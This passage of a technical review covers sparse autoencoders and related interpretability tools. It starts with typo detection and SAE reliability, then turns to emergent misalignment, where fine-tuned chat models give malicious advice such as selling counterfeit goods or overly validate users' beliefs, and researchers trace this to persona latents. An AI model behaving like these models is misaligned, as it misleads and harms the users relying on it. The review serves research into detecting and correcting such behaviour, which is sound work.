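The matrix W computes a value for each latent, b shifts those values up or down, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each latent is either inactive or active with a positive strength. D contains one direction in the model's activation space for each latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength.

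Unlike an autoencoder that compresses its input, an SAE has several times as many latents as x has entries, but training pushes it to use only a few of them at once. It minimizes

loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. As with the β-VAE, the loss doesn't require a latent to match a concept that a person would name.

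Some newer designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs with the penalty, because a fixed limit on active latents would have made counting them pointless.

### Counting latents in misspelled stories

To be sure that typos were OOD, Suresh and colleagues trained their own small model, an 8-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. Its only training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Each token is a single character, so a typo doesn't change how the text is split. They then trained an SAE on each layer's activations for the same stories. The residual stream has 512 entries per token, and each SAE had 4,096 latents according to the main text but 2,048 according to the appendix.

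Next, they took 50 stories from a validation set and misspelled a growing share of the words. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalization. The number of different latents active in a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. In layer 6, the number was nearly 30 percent higher when every word had a typo.

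This count covers a whole story, so it could rise even if no single token activated more latents than before. Typos make a text more varied because a word that is always spelled "dog" in a clean story may appear as "dgo", "fog" and "DOG" in a misspelled one, and each spelling may activate different latents. Counting active latents per token would rule out this explanation.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues also combine the reconstruction error and the active latents in one number, which they call the energy score:

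F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is about 1 for a typical token. The strength of latent i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. The logarithm is large for rare latents, zero for those active on half the examples, and negative for more common ones, which therefore lower the score.

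In the invented example below, s is 2 and the SAE has four latents. Each cell gives the measured value, followed by its contribution to the score, calculated with natural logarithms.

| | Multiplier | "dog" | "dgo" | "walrus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1/s = 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.00 | 3.0 → 1.50 | 2.0 → 1.00 |
| Latent A (p = 0.2) | 1.386 | 2.0 → 2.77 | 1.5 → 2.08 | 2.0 → 2.77 |
| Latent B (p = 0.1) | 2.197 | 1.0 → 2.20 | 0.5 → 1.10 | 0 |
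| Latent C (p = 0.01) | 4.595 | 0 | 0.3 → 1.38 | 1.0 → 4.60 |
| Latent D (p = 0.001) | 6.907 | 0 | 0.2 → 1.38 | 0 |
| Energy score | | 5.97 | 7.44 | 8.37 |

The typo doubles the number of active latents and raises the score. But the correctly spelled "walrus" scores even higher with only two active latents, because one of them is rare. Suresh and colleagues present the second term as a measure of how many latents are active, but it depends on how strong and how rare those latents are.

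Real text gave similar results. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so unfamiliar writing can raise the score more than typos in half the words.

The energy score works well for detecting typos. It reached 0.815 at separating clean stories from stories with typos in 20 percent of the words, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy. With typos in 80 percent of the words, the energy score reached 0.999 and Mahalanobis distance 0.982.

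### Benchmark accuracy and fine-tuning

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They left numerals unchanged, because a wrong digit could make a question impossible to answer.

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though most of its reasoning before answering suggested it had noticed the typos. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

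In Llama, the number of active latents also rose with the number of typos. Suresh and colleagues counted them with an existing SAE for layer 19 from the company Goodfire. But they compared averages for each number of typos, which doesn't show that the questions with the most extra latents were the ones Llama got wrong.

The pattern of the losses also fits the explanation poorly. If extra latents cause the errors and accumulate steadily, as they did in the small GPT-2, accuracy should fall steadily too. But GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points over the first 5 percent of typos and only another 6.1 points between 5 and 75 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI can count latents in that model, so this is only indirect evidence.

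Llama's drop of 15.7 points is even more surprising because only 5 percent of the words had typos. On MMLU-CF, a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training, Llama lost only 7.4 points with typos in 75 percent of the words. Some of the 15.7-point drop may come from typos disrupting Llama's recall of memorized questions. On MMLU-CF, the number of active latents rose by at most 10.2 percent.

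The energy score also helped choose training data. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled stories into ten equal groups by score, fine-tuned a copy of the small GPT-2 on each group, and tested the copies on a mixture of misspelled stories. With scores from layer 6, the copies trained on groups above the 70th percentile had a final loss more than 3 percent below that of the copy trained on the lowest group. The copy trained on the highest group also reached the lowest group's final loss in two thirds of the training steps.

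The same procedure lowered the loss by at most 1.9 percent with Mahalanobis distance and 0.3 percent with entropy. Each figure is relative to that measure's own lowest group, so the comparison doesn't show which measure gives the lowest loss overall. Stories with high energy may also have more disruptive typos, such as a whole word in the wrong case, and counting the changed letters might select them equally well. The gains were very small in Llama, which was probably trained on many typos.

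### Extra latents in the model or in the SAE

The extra latents have at least three possible explanations. Typos may activate irrelevant concepts in the model, as Suresh and colleagues believe, or the model may be doing extra work to recover the intended words. The SAE may also lack latents for misspelled text and approximate an unfamiliar vector with the ones it has, much as a β-VAE without a snow latent would have to encode snow using its latents for rain and brightness.

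The SAE itself may cause some of the 30 percent increase, because nearly all its latents are inactive for any one token. If a typo only added random noise to the vector, the noise would activate some inactive latents and deactivate some active ones. Because far more latents are inactive, the total number of active latents would probably rise, even though the noise carries no concepts. Adding noise of the same size to the activations for clean stories would show how much of the increase noise can explain.

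But typos probably do more than add noise. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined 27 existing SAEs and found that changes to a prompt, including small edits, shift latents consistently. Latents selected for their response to a change moved in the same direction on 95.2 percent of new variants, compared with 75.8 percent for randomly chosen latents. A consistent shift could still come from either the model or the SAE.

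A more direct control is to train a second SAE on both clean and misspelled stories. If the number of active latents still rises by nearly 30 percent, the model's own encoding has probably become more complicated. If most of the rise disappears, the first SAE lacked suitable latents.

The extra latents on misspelled text may also come from the SAE's encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAEs failed to recover known latents in a setting where sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding searches for a small set of directions that fits each input, whereas an SAE computes its latents in a single step. One could keep the directions in D, recompute the latents with sparse coding, and check whether misspelled text still has more active latents.

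Unlike these tests, ablation would show whether the extra latents affect the answer. It involves subtracting their contributions from the residual stream while the model answers a misspelled question. If accuracy improves, the latents were interfering with the answer, and if it falls, they were helping. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) ablated latents in GPT-2 small one at a time and compared the model's output scores before and after. Attribution could first narrow down which latents to ablate.

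Accuracy might well fall. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found "typo neurons" in several language models without using an SAE. These neurons respond more strongly as the number of typos grows, and in larger models they appear to help correct the typos. This is good evidence that the models themselves react to typos, and that part of the reaction is useful.

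The appendices to the typo study don't include an SAE trained on typos or an ablation of the extra latents. Suresh and colleagues repeated the energy score experiments with three more SAEs, each with different random starting weights, and got nearly the same results. But those SAEs were trained on the same clean stories, so they would all lack latents for typos. The checks on MMLU-CF, Shakespeare and poetry show that the effect is not limited to one benchmark or one kind of shift, but they also don't show whether it comes from the model or the SAE.

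The objection is weaker for Llama. Goodfire trained its SAE on activations from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, which presumably contain many typos. The number of active latents still rose on misspelled prompts, though by much less than in the small GPT-2.

The closest thing to an intervention is an experiment in which Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its latents for error-filled speech transcripts moved towards their average values for the correct text. The share of questions about the transcripts that Llama answered with exactly the right words rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent, but the share also rose on correct text, from 60.0 to 67.9 percent. If the benefit came from removing latents that transcription errors had activated, the share on correct text should have risen little. The fine-tuning may have improved something more general, such as how closely Llama's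 answers follow the wording of the text.

### Detecting unusual images and predicting errors

It doesn't matter for detection whether the model or the SAE reacts to an unfamiliar input. Karmacharya and colleagues use SAEs in a detector called SAID, which compares an image's latents with the average latents for the class the classifier predicts. SAID measures the angle between the two vectors at several layers and averages the angles.

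Across eight sets of images with unfamiliar content, SAID averaged 0.924 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. On a ResNet-50, it led by only 0.896 to 0.893, and it did badly on SSB-Hard, a particularly difficult set, scoring 0.643 compared with 0.725 for the best method. Part of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour detector also improved when it used earlier layers, with or without SAEs.

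Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, predict errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. They trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on activations from CLIP's image encoder. For each image, the 300 most active latents go to a small network, which predicts whether CLIP will classify the image correctly. The method has three training stages:

1. Train the SAE on ordinary images.
2. Keep the SAE fixed and train the small network on images labelled by whether CLIP got them right.
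3. Fine-tune both together on more labelled images.

| Input to the failure predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations, no SAE | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| SAE after stage 2 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| SAE after stage 3 | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

The best earlier method in Ma and colleagues' comparison scored 0.917, 0.806 and 0.776. The sparse decomposition accounts for only about 30 percent of the improvement over CLIP's activations, although they call it essential. The rest comes from stage 3, which changes the SAE using labelled failures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking on a different task. Probes on a language model's residual stream outperformed SAE latents at recognizing whether a question can be answered.

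The OOD images in FailSAE's training data had four kinds of corruption, such as blur and speckle noise, and Ma and colleagues built the test set in a similar way. The predictor was therefore trained on examples of the failures it was tested on, which wouldn't be available when diagnosing a new kind of failure. Its results don't show how well it would work on snow or drawings, for example.

Ma and colleagues also took the 1,000 latents active on the most images and counted those that responded to particular classes rather than to many classes or to the style of the image. There were 703 for correctly classified images, 616 for errors on corrupted images and 586 for errors on ordinary images. For pictures of triumphal arches, for example, corruption removed a latent for the underside of an arch from the list of most active latents.

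This resembles Dietterich and Guyer's finding that missing familiar features explain most low scores. But class-specific latents were even scarcer when the model misclassified ordinary images, so their absence seems to be associated more with errors in general than with unfamiliar inputs. Some classes may also have fewer such latents and be harder to classify. Comparing each image with its own corrupted version would control for these class differences.

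In one example, CLIP had labelled a truck "automobile", and setting the latents associated with "automobile" to zero corrected the label. The procedure keeps removing latents until the failure predictor no longer predicts a failure. Such a repair is weak evidence about what caused the error, as with the texture in the invented coral example.

### How reliable SAE latents are

SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn quite different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that such SAEs shared only 30 percent of their latents for one part of Llama 3 8B. SAEs with the L1 penalty, the type used in the typo study, were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

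Suresh and colleagues reply that their method only needs the SAE as a whole to approximate the space of the model's activations, and their repeated runs support this. No single latent has to be interpretable or reappear in another SAE. This is a good defence of the energy score as a detector, but it doesn't justify calling the extra latents "spurious concepts", because that requires knowing what each latent represents and that it has no connection with the text.

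In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation should be open to tests that could prove it wrong. The claim about spurious concepts could meet this standard if someone named the extra latents and then ablated them.

Even latents that seem meaningful may have little to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of these latents predicted their activity about as well as they did for trained models. This is probably because text has its own structure, which even a random network partly preserves. However, latents from the random models tended to respond to only one or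 a few tokens, even in later layers, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens.

This suggests another control for the typo study. One could train an SAE on an untrained copy of the small GPT-2, using clean stories, and then count the active latents on misspelled ones. If the number rises about as much as it does with the trained model, the rise has more to do with the text than with anything the model learned.

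In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed the vectors fairly well, explaining about 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The recovered directions were mostly the common ones, which is a problem for diagnosis because an unusual input may depend on rare ones. The test did not include the type of SAE that Suresh and colleagues used.

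Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. The best of these scored close to normal SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Training could still turn each of its directions by up to 37 degrees, so they were not entirely random. In one type of SAE, fixing the directions completely lowered the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

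A latent can also stay inactive on an input it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a latent, had a language model write similar ones, and measured how often the latent was active on the new texts. Of 1,347 latents with a clear interpretation, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges could not distinguish 79 percent of the missed texts from the originals, close to the 83 percent for texts that had activated the latent. Most latents passed this test, but an inactive latent does not prove that the feature is absent.

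Rare latents are less likely than common ones to stay active when a prompt is paraphrased. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that common latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active on more than 95 percent of paraphrases. For rare latents, the figure was 65.0 percent in a small SAE and 58.5 percent in a larger one that allowed more active latents. Rare latents often barely rank in the top k, so other latents can displace them when the wording changes slightly. SAEs with the L1 penalty set no fixed limit on the number of active latents, but a weak latent can still drop to zero.

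### Choosing training data for an SAE

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares how well two SAEs for the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, represent the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that controls whether the model declines a request. The SAE trained on web text could not represent this direction with a few interpretable latents, while the one trained on chat data did much better. Someone using only the web-text SAE might have wrongly concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

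Reconstruction error can give some warning of this problem. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses an SAE to steer an image classifier, but leaves the classifier's activations unchanged when the error is too high. Suresh and colleagues treat a high error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the model, while *Beyond Interpretability* treats it as a sign that the SAE is unreliable for that input. Either or both can be true, and the error alone can't show which.

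Training an SAE on unusual inputs might help, but *FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that SAEs become unreliable when their training text is OOD for the model, because they may learn quirks of the dataset instead of patterns in the model. Misspelled stories are OOD for the small GPT-2 by design, so an SAE trained on them might learn only the three ways Suresh and colleagues made typos. Testing it on a different kind of typo, such as missing letters, would help detect this. Llama may be a better model for the experiment, since its training data almost certainly contains many typos.

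## A fine-tuned model that misbehaves outside its training topic

The typo study counted latents but did not test whether they affected the answer. Researchers have run many such tests on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

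Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions from a single field, paired with incorrect answers. Copies trained on bad health advice gave misaligned answers to a set of 44 test prompts about 60 percent of the time, while the original model never did. A misaligned copy asked how to make a quick buck might suggest selling counterfeit goods. About a quarter of the test prompts concern health, but copies trained on bad car maintenance advice gave misaligned answers about as often, so the behaviour spreads beyond the training topic. Most of the prompts are OOD for the fine-tuning, though probably not for GPT-4o's original training.

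### Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations before it became a chat model. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and average each latent's activation.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose.
3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000, by adding the latent's direction to the residual stream at every token, and measure misalignment.
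4. Interpret the latents with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activate them most.

For the most promising latents, they raised the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10 percent.

Latent 10 had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original model made 57 percent of answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent because it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. They suggest that GPT-4o learned many such characters from its original training text. The fine-tuning rewards bad health advice, and strengthening a toxic character makes that advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

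Each latent's number is its rank in step 2, which orders latents by how much their activation rose. Of the ten latents with the strongest steering effects, latent 10 rose the most, and the other nine rank between 31 and 573. A large rise in activation is therefore a poor guide to a latent's steering effect.

Ranking by increase also leaves out latents that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) repeats the procedure with the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The latent with the largest drop is normally most active where the assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model. But many of the latents that repaired the fine-tuned models produced little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. Losing the assistant's usual character may make misalignment easier without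 being enough to cause it.

Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, and they could compare two models that differed only by a brief fine-tuning. They expected the activations to stay similar enough for the original SAE to work. An SAE trained beforehand can show which of its latents changed, but it has no latent for anything the fine-tuning created.

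### Ranking latents by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compare completions from one model instead of comparing models. They take a prompt that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimate which latents made the bad completion more likely than the good one.

Let a be the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the direction of one latent. The projection a · d measures how far the activation points in that direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use it in place of the latent's own value, which lets them ignore the SAE's encoder. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability, so it rises as the completion becomes less likely. The latent's contribution is the change in loss when the average replaces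 its projection:

ΔL = L(projection set to ā · d) − L(projection left at a · d)

A positive value means that the latent was supporting the completion. Calculating this exactly would require a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by treating the loss as a straight line near its current value. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a, the slope in the latent's direction is g · d. Multiplying the slope by the distance moved gives

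ΔL ≈ (g · d)(ā · d − a · d) = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

This is activation times gradient, with the average as the baseline. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the latents.

The last step is to subtract the attribution for the good completion from the attribution for the bad one. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt don't depend on what comes afterwards. The two attributions therefore differ only in their gradients:

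difference = ((g_good − g_bad) · d)((a − ā) · d)

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions. The example below uses invented latents and numbers for a single token:

| Latent | Projection | Average | Slope, bad | Slope, good | Attribution, bad | Attribution, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 3 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
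| Careful advice | 0.5 | 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Question format | 6 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Insults | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question format latent is furthest above its average, but it supports both completions equally, so its effects cancel out. The insults latent has the steepest slopes, so it would be the best choice for steering the model towards the bad completion. It gets no credit for this particular answer, though, because it is at its average. The careful advice latent gets credit because it is unusually low, which we would have missed by using a baseline of zero instead of the average.

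Like other uses of activation times gradient, this attribution fails where the curve flattens. Suppose the probability of the bad completion is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the latent's projection and its average is 0. If x is 0.5, the attribution is 0.19, close to the true ΔL of 0.22. If x is 5, the completion has a probability of 99.3 percent. Setting x to 0 would lower this to 50 percent, for a ΔL of 0.69, but the attribution is only 0.03. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this problem and mention integrated gradients as a remedy.

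Even the exact ΔL can miss a cause when latents are redundant. If two latents each add 5 to x, replacing either one alone leaves the probability at 99.3 percent, so neither seems to matter, even though replacing both would cut it to 50 percent.

### Misaligned answers and undue agreement

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from it and selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. The other model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it.

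For comparison, they selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between each misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with each latent in both sets, subtracting it from the misaligned model to see whether behaviour improved and adding it to the well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. In both case studies, the attribution ranking contained more latents that changed behaviour in either direction, and the average effect was larger.

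This favours attribution, but the two rankings used different information. The attribution ranking used completions already sorted into good and bad, while the activation ranking used only the difference between two models. A fairer comparison would also rank latents by how much their activation differs between the good and bad completions. If that ranking did as well as attribution, attribution's advantage would come from the sorted examples and not from the gradients.

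The same latent had the largest difference in attribution in both case studies. It also had the strongest effect of any latent in either top 100 when added to the well-behaved models. It increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The 53 percent must mean percentage points, since the well-behaved model initially showed no misalignment.

The words this latent promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Long political arguments activate it most, while steering with it produces aggressive and sometimes violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent, which describes its effect better than the texts that activate it. They find it surprising that one latent can cause both aggressive rhetoric and overly eager agreement. The two behaviours may share an exaggerated style, since overly eager agreement is also a form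 of exaggeration. The latent could instead disrupt the assistant's usual manner in general, in which case it would worsen many other behaviours too. Steering with it and measuring an unrelated fault, such as errors in arithmetic, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What a ranking by activation can identify

The weakness of activation rankings extends beyond misalignment. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observed activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of changing a latent. In one of their examples, two coordinates always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing. Ordinary data can't reveal this because the two coordinates are always equal, but the gradient can, because it is zero for the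 first coordinate.

They also give an example from a real model, though they picked it after seeing the results. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Zeroing the top latent in an activation-based ranking hardly changed this probability, but zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero and checked whether the output moved in the direction predicted by gradients and by linear probes. Gradients gave the correct direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases where there was an effect, compared with 17 to 35 percent for linear probes. The probes scored below chance partly because they used only the last token, so they often predicted no change for latents active elsewhere, which counted as a wrong answer.

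When the steering was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, attribution also correctly predicted the direction of the effect nearly every time. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Guo and colleagues tested factual recall, arithmetic and similar tasks, so the limits may differ for misalignment. They add that even an accurate attribution doesn't show that a latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or that it is the only mechanism behind it.

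### What steering can prove

As with the robot arm, steering shows that a latent can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in the model that misbehaved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a direction may bypass the computation that normally activates the latent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found clear signs of this gap in four open-weight models. When they steered Gemma 3 27B with a latent that responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", 62 percent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice had produced at most 35 percent, so strong steering can cause much more misalignment than the fine-tuning it is supposed to explain. The latents that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the strongest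 one did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models.

The steering effects depend on which latents are steered, not just on disturbing the model. Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with latents picked at random from the 200 whose activation had risen most, and almost never got coherent misaligned answers. Latents they chose by their descriptions produced such answers far more often, although only about a fifth of all the chosen latents caused misalignment. How much a latent's activation had changed did not predict its steering effect.

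Making a latent more active through training may not be enough to cause misalignment either. For each of 23 such latents, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web pages that activated it most, and the latent became more active in 21 cases. But models trained on the pages for three of these latents, whose behaviour was measured, often became incoherent and only rarely misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material caused more misalignment, with up to 10.8 percent of answers misaligned.

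Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested Qwen2.5-14B by adding and removing a small set of activation directions. To find these directions, Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice before any fine-tuning, attributing them once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and took the differences in activation.

| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
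|---|---|---|
| Add to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers | No misalignment |
| Remove throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% misaligned answers |
| Remove after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Almost no change |

These directions can cause more misalignment than the fine-tuning did, yet removing them from the finished model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. The rest may reach the output by other routes, or the removal may have been too weak. Removing the directions during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment completely, but the resulting model didn't give bad advice on the training topic either. The intervention may therefore have kept the model from learning to give bad advice at all, not just from generalizing it to other topics.

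Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closer to separating the two. They chose latents that could both cause misalignment in the original Llama 3.1 8B and repair it in a fine-tuned copy. During a new round of fine-tuning, they penalized the model whenever one of these latents moved in the harmful direction. Averaged over six training topics, misalignment fell by 93 percent, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4 percent. This is good evidence that the bad behaviour normally spreads through these latents. But the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued longer, apparently through other latents or layers.

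The persona explanation may not cover every case. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training only a small set of added weights on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misaligned persona, while training all the weights moved them away from it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

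A stricter test of the "provocative" latent would keep its activation within the range it reached without steering. One could hold it at the well-behaved model's level while the misaligned model answers, and count how many bad answers disappear. One could also raise it in the well-behaved model only as far as it rose in the misaligned one. If both changes had large effects, it would be much harder to argue that the behaviour was an artefact of steering.

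### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Some effects of fine-tuning are visible even on text unrelated to the training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the original activations from the new ones, averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens, and translated the result into words without an SAE. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista, the model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

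The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. An AI agent given these words and steered texts, along with five chances to question each model, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 chances.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards finance on every input. To test this, they took three models trained on false facts and restored the original activations along the direction of the shift. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, and the third got slightly worse at it, perhaps because its activations had changed so much that any replacement was disruptive.

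A constant shift of this kind would also affect rankings by activation change, because latents for the training topic could rise on every prompt without causing misalignment. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over nine training datasets, and Vetter and colleagues by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare two completions from the same model, so a shift that favours both equally cancels out.

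The traces became much weaker when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, and ordinary chat training left few or none. Researchers who test their tools on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore overestimate how well they would work on a model whose bad behaviour came from broad training.

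## A model that answers English prompts in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Nobody had introduced this fault deliberately, unlike the misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the investigators did not know in advance which part of the training had caused it.

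In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English sentences. They used the descriptions to find faulty training examples, although many statements in such descriptions are false.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

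An SAE rewrites an activation as a list of latents, which someone then has to name, whereas an NLA rewrites it as a short text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the activation reconstructor computes an activation from the words. For a single token, the process has four steps:

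1. Run the model on a text and take its residual stream vector h, about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where the vector for a word would normally go.
3. Let the verbalizer write a description of up to about 500 tokens.
4. Give the reconstructor only this description and let it compute an estimate ĥ.

Training minimizes the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

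loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20 to 40 percent of the variation. The cause of a failure could lie in the missing part.

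The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They first trained both parts on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and then continued training with reinforcement learning.

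The two parts could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### From the descriptions to the training data

In one transcript, the user wrote in English and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly characterized the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was really Russian. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, so that word can't have triggered the early mentions, because activations on earlier tokens can't depend on a later word.

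The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. So the model didn't need the word "vodka" to switch languages, but the test doesn't identify which cues were enough.

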